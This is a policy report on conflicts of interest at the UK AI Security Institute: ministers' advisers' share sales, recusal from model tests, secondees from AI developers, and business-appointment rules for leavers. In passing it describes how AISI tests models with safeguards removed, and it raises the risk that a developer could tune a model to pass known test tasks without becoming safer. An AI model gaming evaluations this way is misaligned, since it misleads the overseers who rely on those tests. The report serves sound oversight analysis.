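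Hogarth told the podcast *The Amol Rajan Connection* that the decision had been very expensive and that he had a mortgage. He said someone who helps make the rules for AI should not own shares in a large AI company, and that he did not think the British public would accept it. NTV, citing the Daily Mail, reported that "ugly" examples of corruption during the pandemic had influenced him. He may well have wanted to sell for these reasons, but selling was also a condition he had agreed with the department.

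### Clifford's terms as the prime minister's adviser

Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025, for a one-year term. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register of his interests, reproduces 15 conditions from his terms of appointment. The general conditions required him to review his declaration every year, get permission for new jobs and stay out of any matter in which he had a financial interest.

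Further conditions applied to companies with a significant part of their business in AI applications, model training, safety tools, digital skills in the UK, or computing and digital infrastructure. This was a much broader scope than Hogarth's, which suited a job concerned with the growth of the whole industry. During his appointment Clifford had to follow these rules for companies in scope:

- He could not make new investments or take part in decisions to invest or sell.
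- He could not change the size of his existing holdings without the Permanent Secretary's written consent.
- If he got consent to sell, the Permanent Secretary could decide whether he kept any rise in value since the day before his appointment.
- He could not change his investment in a fund if he was a passive minority investor with more than about £2,500 in any one of its companies.

He also had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. Hogarth had to do so only where he had a financial interest.

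The £2,500 limit shows how a fund exception can take account of the size of a holding. An investor with £50,000 in a fund spread equally over ten companies has £5,000 in each, so the restriction applies. If the fund owned 25 companies, the investor would have £2,000 in each and could add to the investment or withdraw it. Even above the limit, Clifford only had to leave his investment as it was, not sell it.

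Clifford had to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell his shares in only one company, Faculty. If he could not sell them within six months, he and DSIT would decide what to do next. He could not sell them for more than their value when he signed the agreement. For a private company, that value could be the most recent valuation. If there had been none in the past year, Clifford and the company could set the price and discuss it with DSIT. He had sold all his Faculty shares by 24 February 2025, six weeks after he started.

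Clifford's terms capped the price of his Faculty shares, while Hogarth's register describes a fixed price. If Clifford's shares had been worth £50,000 when he signed and £60,000 when he sold, he would have received £50,000. If they had fallen to £40,000, he would have received £40,000. He therefore could not profit from helping the company before the sale, but he could still lose money.

Some restrictions continued for ten weeks after the appointment ended. Clifford had to stay out of all investment decisions. He could not give investment advice to Entrepreneur First, or any advice to in-scope companies it had invested in. Entrepreneur First also agreed not to invest in in-scope companies that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The Permanent Secretary could lift these restrictions early after confirming that Clifford had no commercially valuable confidential information about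 government policy in the area.

Ten weeks may be too short for someone who knows about a policy the government plans to announce a year later. Clifford had to discuss any such knowledge with the Permanent Secretary when he left, but the terms do not set out what should follow from it.

### Whether Clifford had separate terms for AISI

These conditions applied to Clifford as the prime minister's adviser, and they mention AISI only once, in clause 14. It says that DSIT did not expect his role as AISI's vice-chair, or as chair of the government's research funding agency ARIA, to conflict with the adviser's job. If he thought a conflict might arise, he had to tell the Permanent Secretary. The clause covers conflicts between his public roles, but not between his shares and his work for AISI.

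In September 2024, someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under the Freedom of Information Act for the declarations Clifford had made, both for his work at AISI and for a government review of AI policy he had led that summer. DSIT's *Response* (2024) pointed to a newly published declaration and released his terms of appointment for the review, which included measures the Permanent Secretary had agreed for managing his conflicts of interest. It did not identify any conditions for his work at AISI, and none are public, though DSIT may have agreed some.

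This leaves long periods for which his obligations at AISI are unknown. He had been on AISI's advisory board for 14 months before he became the prime minister's adviser, and he still owned Faculty shares at the end of that time. The conditions he then accepted were broad enough to cover many companies relevant to AISI, but most of these conditions applied only while he was the prime minister's adviser.

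Clifford left his job as the prime minister's adviser in 2025, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as vice-chair of AISI's advisory board on 9 January 2026. If that was correct, he may have spent some months on the board after the published restrictions expired. But the register may have been out of date, because it also still listed him as the prime minister's adviser.

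### What the two agreements leave in place

The table compares Hogarth's published terms with the ones Clifford accepted as the prime minister's adviser. The two sets of terms cover different jobs, so a difference between them does not necessarily mean that DSIT treated one man more leniently.

| Subject | Hogarth, as chair of AISI | Clifford, as the prime minister's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those directly related to AISI's work | Those with significant business in AI, digital skills or computing infrastructure |
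| Shares he already owned | Sell; no personal gain from Stability AI | Keep unchanged unless he has consent; try to sell Faculty |
| Price of shares sold | Value in June 2023 | For Faculty, no more than the value at signing |
| Procurement | Step back if he has a financial interest | Step back from all decisions |
| Passive investments in funds | Exempt, with no published limit | No changes if he has over £2,500 in one company |
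| After the job ends | No published restrictions | Ten weeks |

Hogarth's agreement dealt with shares better than Clifford's did. Once Hogarth had sold his stake in Anthropic, he could not gain or lose from it whatever AISI found. Clifford's terms stopped him from trading on what he learned, but his advice could still change the value of the shares he kept. If he had £100,000 in a company that rents out computing power, and a policy he recommended raised its value by 10%, he would gain £10,000.

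His register listed 39 direct investments besides Faculty, including Helsing, which develops AI for the military, and the San Francisco Compute Company. None was in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these shares were less of a problem for AISI's model tests than for his job as adviser.

Clifford's terms also gave him a reason not to sell shares during his appointment if he expected the company to grow. If a holding had risen from £10,000 to £15,000 since he was appointed, the Permanent Secretary could allow him to sell it but refuse to let him keep the extra £5,000. If he waited until the appointment ended, he could keep the full value of the shares. DSIT could have avoided this problem by requiring him to sell the most relevant holdings at the start, as it did with Faculty.

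Clifford's terms, however, did more to prevent the use of confidential information in an investment business. He had to stay out of all investment decisions, while Hogarth's published undertaking covers only Plural's investments in companies directly in scope. The same restriction and a limit on fund investments would have strengthened Hogarth's terms, but he could then have done much less of his job at Plural.

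Holdings through other companies are hard to handle under either approach. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Entrepreneur First held about 12% of the health technology company Accurx for Clifford and other investors. Clifford's register lists his shares in Entrepreneur First and his unpaid seat on Accurx's board, but not this stake. His terms covered interests held "through other investment routes", so they could restrict a holding missing from the published list.

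Hogarth's family may also keep investments. His wife runs Supercritical, a carbon-removal start-up, and has invested in other companies, not named in the register, that the department judged to be outside AISI's scope. The agreement's main condition is that Hogarth himself would not hold investments related to AISI's work. The published summary does not cover what would happen if one of his wife's companies came into scope. He could still benefit from her shares, since couples often share their money. The department's main remedy would be to limit his work, as it would for a researcher whose spouse had such investments.

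Hogarth and Clifford also had financial ties to each other. Clifford owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chairs, and had invested in Plural Platform, a fund that appears to belong to Hogarth's firm. These ties have little to do with the safety of AI models, but they could make it awkward for either man to challenge how the other handled a conflict of interest. The terms in the two registers do not mention these ties.

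## Stepping back from work on a particular company

Hogarth's agreement required him to stay out of certain purchasing and investment decisions, but it did not mention model tests. AISI does not appear to have published a rule on when its researchers must stay out of testing a particular company's models. The general civil service guidance requires managers to remove an actual conflict of interest, so a researcher who owns OpenAI shares should probably not test OpenAI's models. Her manager would still have to decide how much related work she should avoid.

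### What counts as working on a test

A researcher can influence a test without using the model. Someone has to choose the model, negotiate access to it, design the test, run it, interpret the results and edit the report. A shareholder who steps back only while her colleagues run the test can still take part in the other five stages.

The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, describes much of this work. It presents independent testers as legitimate partly because of their "absence of conflicts of interest", but it contains no rule on recusal at any stage.

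| Stage | What a biased person could do | What AISI has published about the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Leave a model out or delay its test | AISI focuses on models likely to match or beat the best available |
| Negotiating access | Accept too little time or a restricted version | A list of the access AISI wants, but not who negotiates it |
| Designing the test | Pick tasks that suit one company's models | Research directors and outside advisers review designs in advance |
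| Running the test | Give up early or use weak prompts | Staff agree guidelines in advance; named lists limit access |
| Interpreting the results | Treat a borderline result as safe | Staff set scoring methods and points of comparison in advance |
| Editing the report | Soften or leave out a finding | Staff draft the report before they receive the model |

AISI's main protection against bias is to settle as much as possible about a test before it receives the model. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring methods, the planned analysis and the kind of headline claims to expect. AISI does this mainly to save time and improve quality, but it also makes it harder for a tester to change the scoring after seeing that her old company has done badly.

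Staff still choose the final prompts and settings after they get access, and at this point a lack of effort is hard to spot.

A biased researcher could also spare a company more thorough testing by dismissing the first results as unsurprising. AISI's plan, which it called a work in progress, was to start with automated tests that took a few days. If the results were concerning or surprising, one or two weeks of further work would follow, some of it by human experts, and then several weeks of intensive testing if the concern remained.

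The person who negotiates access to a model can limit the testing before it begins. AISI wants a version of the model without its usual refusals, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and enough time to use both. If a negotiator with shares in the company accepted only ten days of access, even impartial testers could not run tests that take several weeks.

Editors can soften a report without changing any of its results, and they may have a reason to do so even if they own no shares. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls. It rarely challenged the companies' redactions unless they seemed important, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible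 nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions. AISI is under similar pressure because it also relies on the companies for access.

Testers can at least tell readers about conflicts that remain. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose any potential conflicts of interest in producing and reporting their results. The AI Security Institute presents the article on its website, though this does not commit it to following the advice.

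### How AISI could keep someone off a test

AISI could enforce recusal with a system it already has. *Early lessons* describes groups of staff with different levels of access, each with a list of named members who see only what they need for their work. AISI also gives a code name to each main AI company and to each test of an unreleased model. A manager could keep a shareholder off a test by leaving her off the list, and she might not know the test was taking place.

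These lists exist to protect commercial secrets and dangerous information. There is no public evidence that anyone compares them with staff declarations of interests. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a similar system, in which only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on. METR also introduced its system to protect confidentiality, so an access list alone does not show that an organisation uses it to manage conflicts of interest.

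Access lists work better for running a test than for designing one. A researcher who is not on the list for OpenAI's next model may have written the cyberattack tasks months earlier, before anyone knew which model would be tested on them first. The risk of bias is smaller if every company's model gets the same tasks, but a former OpenAI employee may still have a good idea of which tasks OpenAI's models do well on.

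The people who test a model know who made it despite the code names, but AISI could hide this from the experts who grade the answers. Graders given unlabelled answers from several companies' models could not easily favour one company, although they might recognise some models by their writing style. AISI also uses automatic scoring, which leaves less room for favouritism, but people still write the marking instructions.

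### An invented example: three developers and a team of six

AISI does not publish the size of its testing teams. Four experts took part in the anthrax test described earlier, so a team of six is a reasonable assumption for an example. In this example, the team tests models from three developers, A, B and C, and each test needs at least three people, including a biologist.

- Two biologists used to work at A and own shares in it.
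- An engineer used to work at B and owns shares in it.
- A programmer used to work at C but has sold her shares.
- The other two members have no ties to any developer.

The table shows how many of the six could work on each test under three possible rules.

| Rule | Test of A | Test of B | Test of C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shareholders avoid their own company | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Shareholders and former employees avoid their own company | 4 | 5 | 5 |
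| Former employees avoid their old company; shareholders avoid all three | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Under the first rule, at least four people can work on every test, but nobody can do the biological part of the test of A because both biologists have to avoid A. Under the third rule, the biologists and the engineer, half of the team, can't do any testing, so no test has a biologist. The test of C also has too few people.

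If all three shareholders sold their shares, the first rule would exclude nobody. The second and third rules would then have the same effect as each other, and would still bar the biologists from work on A because they used to work there. AISI could end that restriction after a fixed period, hire a third biologist or borrow one from another part of government. It can probably replace a programmer more easily than a specialist in dangerous viruses.

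As a compromise, a biologist could brief the testers on A's safeguards and then leave. They would gain some of her knowledge without letting her judge the results, but they would struggle to tell whether she had left out the weakness that could do A the most damage.

### Shares in a rival

The third rule is severe, but it would deal with the bias that a shareholder in company A may have when she tests a rival, company B. The direction of that bias is hard to predict. If B did badly, its customers might move to A, but the public might also come to distrust every company's chatbots, which could lower the value of her shares.

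Tests of different companies' models are also hard to separate. AISI compares new models with other leading models, so a report on company B's model may include company A's scores. A researcher who is supposed to avoid work on company A would then be working with its results. The companies also have financial ties. Google has invested heavily in Anthropic, so a former Google DeepMind employee with Alphabet shares has an indirect stake in a competitor of her old employer.

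American ethics rules offer one way to decide which cases count. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires federal employees to stay out of a matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on their financial interests. An official explanation of the underlying law, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, describes this as a close causal link between the matter and the interest.

By that standard, a shareholder in OpenAI should probably avoid a test that could delay OpenAI's next launch. Whether she could test an Anthropic model would depend on how the test might affect OpenAI. If both companies were about to release similar coding tools, delaying Anthropic's could clearly help OpenAI. If the model had been on sale for a year and few people still used it, the effect on her shares would be much harder to predict. AISI could use this approach to avoid excluding every shareholder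 from every test, but its managers would need to understand the market as well as the science.

### Leaders who oversee every test

Recusal is least practical for the people in charge. AISI's research directors review the designs of its tests, and AISI uses many of the same methods for different companies. A director with shares in one developer could hand decisions about that company to a deputy. But the deputy would probably know which result the director preferred, and would still report to the director, who might influence the deputy's career.

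A chief technology officer has a similar problem with shared software. AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a framework it built for running and scoring them, so a change to Inspect could affect every developer's results. Outsiders can examine Inspect's code because it is open source, but they cannot examine a private decision about which prompts to try.

For leaders who own shares, selling them is therefore much better than stepping back. DSIT took this approach with Hogarth's stake in Anthropic. A past job is a harder problem because a leader can't get rid of it. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became research director. Two of the three pre-launch tests that TIME identified were of those companies' models.

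No public record shows whether Irving stepped back from any test or owned shares that would have required him to. If AISI had kept him away from both former employers, he could have worked on only one of the three companies. In his case, it would have been more sensible for him to declare his past jobs and for someone without those ties to check his decisions.

### What tester anonymity means for outside checks

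The developers' promise not to require testers to identify themselves protects the testers from pressure, but it also removes a possible check on their conflicts of interest. A company knows who used to work for it and, if it is private, who owns its shares. It would also have good reason to object if someone who had recently left a rival wrote a damaging report on its model, but it cannot do so without knowing who the testers were.

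Journalists and the public have even less information. They can often find out where a researcher used to work, but not which models she has tested at AISI. A full public register of the staff's shares might show that a researcher owned shares in Anthropic, but readers still wouldn't know whether she had tested Claude.

*Early lessons* calls for regular technical discussions with a company's specialists before and during a test, so the company probably learns who some of the testers are. Those testers may feel more pressure to be lenient than colleagues the company never meets.

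The government could check for conflicts without giving the companies any names. An auditor could compare the access list for each test with the declarations of interests, including those of the managers who approved the report. AISI could then publish how many people stepped back from tests of a particular company over the year. In a small team, colleagues might still guess who they were, so it would be safer to combine the figures for several tests. AISI has not published such figures.

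### Rules at other testing organisations

Some other testing organisations have published more specific rules. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits it to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain.

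The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) is a criminal law that covers federal employees who work on matters in which they have a financial interest. It applies to staff at AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the centre is part of the Commerce Department. Until recently, CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

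The EU's Staff Regulations set the rules for the staff of its AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act sets the rules for the panel of outside scientists who advise the office.

| People covered | What triggers the rule | Remedy | Penalty | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's civil servants | An interest that creates a risk to their judgement | The manager decides; options include stepping back and selling | Possible disciplinary action for failing to declare | None for most staff |
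| Apollo Research staff | A financial interest in the company under evaluation | Step back from that evaluation | None in the published norms | None in the published norms |
| METR staff | A conflict of interest in an assessment of a company | Reduce the conflict where possible | None in its public summary | Remaining conflicts, in the report |
| US centre's staff, under the United States Code | A known financial interest in a matter, including a spouse's or minor child's | Step back, unless an exemption or waiver applies | Criminal penalties | Individual waivers, on request |
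| EU AI Office staff | A personal interest that could impair independence | Report it; the employer can take them off the matter | Disciplinary action | No general public register |
| EU scientific panel | Ties to AI providers or other conflicts | Members must be independent of providers; the AI Office manages conflicts | None specific in the AI Act's article on the panel | Published declarations of interests |

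Apollo's rule is the easiest to apply, because a researcher with shares in a company knows at once that she cannot evaluate it. But the rule covers only "that specific evaluation", so she could still test a rival or design methods that Apollo later used on the company. The rule also does not cover former employees of the company who have sold their shares. Apollo separately addresses some of its own conflicts by refusing investments from companies it evaluates and payment that depends on a result.

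AISI could adopt Apollo's rule without changing many decisions, since its managers should usually reach the same ones under the civil service guidance. Recruits would know in advance which company they could not test. Managers could still decide harder cases, such as shares in a rival, individually.

METR's approach is more flexible, but readers have to judge how much a disclosed conflict matters. It also works only if the tester publishes a report. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people make biological weapons, discloses its funding and other relevant conflicts in public reports. It lets developers mark confidential business information for redaction but doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. AISI often keeps its results private, so it would need another way to disclose conflicts in those cases.

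The EU rules are stricter about ownership than Apollo's. EU officials may not keep a stake in a business that their institution has authority over or deals with if the stake is large enough to impair their independence. Under a similar standard, an AISI researcher with a large stake in a developer would normally have to sell it. The EU also requires its outside scientists' declarations to be published, which gives the public information that it does not have about AISI's researchers.

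The American law covers more of the work on a test than Apollo's rule appears to. It applies to employees who take part "personally and substantially", which includes advising, recommending or investigating. An employee who designed a test of a company's model or interpreted its results could break the law without making the final decision. The law seems most likely to apply when CAISI tests a particular company's model under an agreement with that company. CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. General research on testing methods would be harder to classify.

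An American official can get permission to work despite a financial interest, but only if she discloses it in full and first receives a written decision that it is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. Members of the public can request a copy of the decision, though the government may withhold some details. In Britain, someone could make a freedom of information request about a tester at AISI, but the civil service guidance does not give the public a specific right to see the manager's decision.

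The American centre also shows the limits of rules about personal interests. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the government might alter or play down the centre's findings to help the technology industry. The conflict-of-interest law would still apply to officials' shares, but it would not protect officials from political pressure over a test result.

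## Secondments, dual posts and moves back to industry

The organisation that lends a secondee to AISI still employs her and expects her back. If it is an AI developer, she has a closer tie to it than a former employee who has kept some shares.

AISI advertised secondments in 2024, and its careers page still mentioned them in November 2026. The 2024 jobs lasted no more than two years, so even recruits who had cut their ties to a developer would soon have to consider their next job.

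### Who employs and pays a secondee

The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, a guide with template contracts and a 2020 copyright date, describes the usual terms. The department, the home organisation and the secondee negotiate each contract, so AISI's may differ. The table shows the template terms for someone joining a department from outside the civil service.

| Subject | Template terms |
|---|---|
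| Employer | The home organisation throughout |
| Salary | The home organisation pays; the department reimburses basic salary and pension contributions |
| Bonuses and benefits | The home organisation decides and pays |
| Daily supervision | The department |
| Performance reviews | The home organisation, with information from the department |
| Conduct | The Civil Service Code, the Official Secrets Acts and the department's rules, plus any stricter rules of the home organisation |
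| Discipline | The home organisation's procedures |
| Early ending | Either side can give notice |

On these terms, a developer would have a lot of influence over a secondee at AISI. It would set her bonus and review her performance, and it could call her back during a test by giving the agreed notice. The developers' promise not to make testers identify themselves would not protect her, because her employer would already know she was at AISI. The home organisation also normally supplies the contract, so a developer's lawyers might write the first draft.

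Under the template, a secondee may not work for her home organisation, apart from agreed exceptions such as a small amount of handover work, but she may still attend its training courses and meetings. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024), which covers a separate scheme that brings technology specialists into government, recommends regular contact with the home organisation, including conversations about the secondee's career before she returns. Such contact is harmless when a software company lends an engineer to a department that doesn't buy its products, but a tester at AISI could end up discussing her promotion with the company whose model she had just tested.

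The company must not ask the secondee for the department's secrets, during the secondment or afterwards, and the department must not require her to reveal the company's. This makes a developer's employee less useful to AISI because, although she could use her general skill at finding faults in models, AISI could not make her explain how her employer trains its models.

If any of the three parties finds a conflict of interest, they must tell the other two in writing. All three then try to manage it, and if they cannot, the secondment must end.

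### Shares that vest during a secondment

Under the template, the home organisation keeps paying a secondee's normal remuneration, including variable pay and "all benefits". This would probably include share awards, so they could keep vesting while she worked for AISI.

Suppose a developer has promised an engineer £400,000 of shares that vest evenly over four years. If their value stays the same, she will receive £100,000 of shares during a 12-month secondment and £200,000 during a 24-month one. The £100,000 is almost as much as the £105,000 starting salary that AISI advertised for a senior research scientist in 2024. AISI would reimburse the company for her basic salary, while the company gave her a second income that depended on its success.

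Pausing the vesting schedule would not solve the problem, because she would still receive the shares after returning to the company, and a damaging report could lower their value.

Applicants are asked in the brochure to declare their shareholdings and any "overlap between the 'home' role and secondment role". An engineer on secondment from an AI developer would have almost total overlap if she tested her employer's model. If AISI moved her to a rival's model instead, she might learn its weaknesses before launch and take that knowledge back to her employer. Research that did not involve any company's confidential models would be safer, but AISI might then find it easier to borrow someone from a university.

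### The jobs AISI advertised in 2024

In one notice, the AI Safety Institute offered a senior research scientist £105,000 to £135,000 a year to work under Yarin Gal, the Oxford professor who was then a research director, on subjects such as new ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In the other, it offered a research scientist £85,000 to £135,000 to help test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

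Both jobs were for 12 to 24 months, and applications were due by 28 August 2024. The notices listed three types of contract: "Temporary (not fair and open)", loan and secondment. A loan brings in a civil servant from another department. AISI also offered secondments to staff of accredited public bodies outside the departments.

The phrase "not fair and open" is a technical term, not an admission of favouritism. By law, the civil service must normally choose people on merit through a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows ten exceptions, and its *Exceptions* lists temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills among them. AISI still advertised the jobs publicly and planned coding tests and several interviews, but it did not have to meet the full legal standard.

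The Commission's interim chief executive, Kate Owen, gave AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit. Owen says in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that people appointed by exception are civil servants and must follow the Civil Service Code. Secondees remain employees of another organisation, but their contracts also require them to follow the code.

The Civil Service Commission (2024) explained in a review that departments can use most exceptions without asking it, usually for a maximum of two years. The two-year maximum probably explains AISI's 24-month limit. The Commission must approve appointments at a salary of £97,000 or more. The senior scientist was paid more than that, but £54,710 was base pay and the rest was an allowance. The department could therefore decide alone only if the allowance did not count towards the threshold.

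The Commission considers why a department cannot fill the job through open competition or with existing staff. It leaves background checks and questions of propriety to the department, so its approval would not have settled any conflict of interest.

AISI also told people who did not meet the civil service's nationality rules that it might be able to second them from their current employer or from a third party. The rules do not apply to secondees who remain employees of an outside organisation. For an American engineer at OpenAI, the current employer would have been a developer whose models AISI tests, and neither notice excluded such companies. A third party such as a university would have been a better choice, because the engineer could have left OpenAI before starting. By November 2026, AISI could hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, so it had less need for such secondments.

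The notices and the careers page do not identify any secondees, so they do not show whether a developer or a research non-profit has ever lent staff to AISI. Other official records could help. Each year, departments send the Commission their number of inward secondments, and each month the Commission publishes the exceptions it has approved at higher salaries. But the annual numbers alone would not show which organisations the secondees came from, which is what matters for conflicts of interest.

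### Academics with two posts

In both job notices, AISI asked applicants to work at least four days a week, which would have left a professor at most one working day for students and a laboratory. AISI also said in the senior scientist notice that it already employed machine learning professors from Oxford and Cambridge.

Gal and Chris Summerfield both came to AISI from Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Secondments* explains that the university remains the legal employer of staff it lends to other organisations. This policy does not show whether either man was on secondment, worked part-time for each employer or took leave from the university. The arrangement matters because Oxford would have kept its obligations as his employer during a secondment, while AISI would also have been his employer under a part-time contract.

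An academic with posts at both a university and AISI has less direct ties to developers than someone whose promotion a developer decides. But a developer may pay for his doctoral students or give his laboratory free computing time, and he may fear losing this support if he writes a harsh report. He could also face a conflict if he helped AISI decide which universities receive its research grants.

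In its guidance for academics who join it as fellows, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, 2026) requires each fellow to declare their university as an interest, along with any grants the university receives from the department or is bidding for, even if the fellow is not involved. AISI could adopt a similar rule that also covers money from AI developers. A professor would then have to declare a developer's gift to his laboratory even if none of it went to him.

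Dual posts within government can create a conflict of interest even without a commercial employer. Jade Leung split her time between AISI and her job as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). A prime minister may want a company to invest in Britain just as AISI is preparing a critical report on its model, and an adviser with both jobs would feel that pressure more than a tester would.

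### Why short posts make the next job matter

Someone with a permanent job can ignore the developers' job advertisements for years. An AISI researcher on a fixed-term contract may need to find another job before it ends. If she starts looking six months before then, she is job hunting for half of a 12-month contract or a quarter of a 24-month one.

A researcher who is looking for a job in industry may be testing the model of a company that has just interviewed her. The conflict starts before she has an offer, and she might not see a friendly conversation with a recruiter as an outside interest. The government's rules on leavers deal mainly with the period after she has found a job. AISI could ask testers to tell their managers as soon as they begin talking to a developer, and take them off that company's tests until the talks end. Researchers may be reluctant to reveal that they want to leave,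 so this would work best if managers treated such disclosures as routine.

Short contracts also have advantages. They let AISI borrow people who would never accept a civil service career and keep its knowledge of the newest models up to date. A researcher who knows she can return to industry may also be more willing to argue with her managers at AISI. The risk depends on how many developers might hire her. If only three companies need her skills, offending one could leave her with two possible employers.

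### The rules for leavers

The business appointment rules apply to civil servants who take outside jobs after leaving, and to secondees. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, last updated on 13 October 2025, sets different requirements for different grades. The lowest grade in the senior civil service (SCS) is SCS1.

| Grade | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need an application | Who considers it | Published advice |
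|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 and below | One year | Those that meet a listed test | The department | Not required |
| SCS1 and SCS2 | Two years | Those that meet a listed test | The department | Yes, once the job starts or is public |
| SCS3 and above | Two years | All, including unpaid ones | The Civil Service Commission | Yes, once the job starts or is public |

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* allow departments to extend the one-year period to two years for particular jobs in exceptional cases. Leavers who need permission must get it before they accept or announce a job.

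A tester who wanted to join a developer would almost certainly have to apply for permission. The listed criteria include whether she had official dealings with the company in her last two years and whether she saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Someone who had tested an unreleased Google model would therefore need permission to join Anthropic, even if she had never worked on Claude.

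Most of AISI's researchers are probably in the first row of the table. The research scientist job notice gave a base salary of £42,495 to £68,770, which suggests a grade below the senior civil service. The additional allowance does not change the grade. The rules would then apply for only a year, and DSIT would not have to publish its advice. A deputy director in charge of recruitment, who might never have seen a test result, would face two years of restrictions and public scrutiny.

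The department can impose conditions on the new job. It can ban the leaver from lobbying the government, keep her away from certain subjects or make her wait before starting. If no condition would be enough, it can advise her that the job is unsuitable. Everyone must keep privileged information confidential.

A lobbying ban makes sense for a policy official, but few engineers lobby ministers. A developer that hires a former tester could gain her knowledge of its rivals' models and of AISI's methods. If she knew which tasks AISI would use, her new employer could train its model to do well on them without making it safer. More useful conditions would therefore bar her from helping to prepare for AISI's tests, or make her wait until her knowledge was out of date. Six months might be long enough for a rival to launch the model she knew about, but AISI may use the same testing methods for much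 longer.

A researcher on AISI's top rate who left and had to wait six months before starting a new job would lose about £72,500 in salary, unless the department continued to pay her. If recruits expected such a wait, some would turn AISI down.

The guidance is also more lenient towards people returning to their former profession, because they had experience in it before joining the government. An engineer who came from OpenAI and wanted to go back could therefore receive lighter conditions than an academic going there for the first time. This is fair as far as her skills are concerned, but she would know as much about Anthropic's unreleased models as the academic would.

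Secondees returning to their old jobs usually do not have to apply, because, according to Government Digital and Data, the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. For a developer's employee, this relies heavily on an agreement signed before anyone knew which models she would see. AISI could require a new check before she returned.

### Who replaced the old committee

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the next jobs of ministers and the most senior officials until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. Markson (2025) reported in *Revolving-doors shakeup* that its former chair, Eric Pickles, had told MPs it was "dead in the water, next to useless". Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and senior officials to the Civil Service Commission, according to *ACOBA's closure* (2025).

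Gisela Stuart, the head of the Civil Service Commission, wrote in *Advising on exits* (2025) that the Commission would now advise on exits from the civil service as well as regulate entry. In an early case, Michael Potter, the former government chief digital officer, applied to take a paid part-time role at an AI trade body. The Commission's *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026) contains its advice.

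This reform made little difference to AISI's testers. ACOBA did not handle applications from people of their grade, and neither does the Commission. Their own department decides on those applications, and it has to weigh the risk posed by a researcher's next job against its wish to stay on good terms with the developers and future recruits.

### Who left, and on what conditions

DSIT's published lists of leavers for July 2023 to September 2024 and January 2025 to March 2026 include nobody whose job title mentions AISI. This is weak evidence about AISI's researchers, because DSIT does not have to publish advice for lower grades and a job title may not name the team.

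Two people on the lists did join Anthropic. DSIT gave them very different conditions:

- Daisy McGregor, deputy director for international AI policy, left on 28 February 2025 and joined Anthropic's policy team on 18 March. She could not engage with the government for three months or lobby it for Anthropic's particular benefit for a year.
- James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. His published conditions did not include a waiting period or a lobbying ban.

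McGregor also had to withdraw from all live policy discussions before she left. Her conditions still allowed her to work on Anthropic's new agreement with the government, which included cooperation with AISI on testing. For the rest of his time in government, Lowe had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic. Both had to keep privileged information confidential.

The difference is reasonable if DSIT was mainly worried about lobbying, since McGregor's new job involved external affairs and Lowe's was technical. But Lowe's conditions would be a poor precedent for AISI, because a tester under them could examine a rival's unreleased model one day and start work at Anthropic the next, with only her duty of confidentiality to stop her from using what she had learned.

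Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, received stricter conditions when he became a part-time adviser to Anthropic, which Clifford later joined. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) barred Sunak from lobbying the government or initiating contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, and limited his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. These restrictions lasted for two years from the day he left office, and 14 months of that had passed when ACOBA considered the job. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. He came under the separate rules for ministers, and ACOBA considered him a special case because a prime minister has access to information from across the government.

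Not all of the best-known people to leave AISI itself went to developers. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped to create it, left the civil service in August 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* quoted his promise to keep working on "advancing global progress in AI", but he did not name a new employer. DSIT reported making no decisions on business appointments between April and September that year, so Rajkumar may not have needed permission for his next job, or may have applied later.

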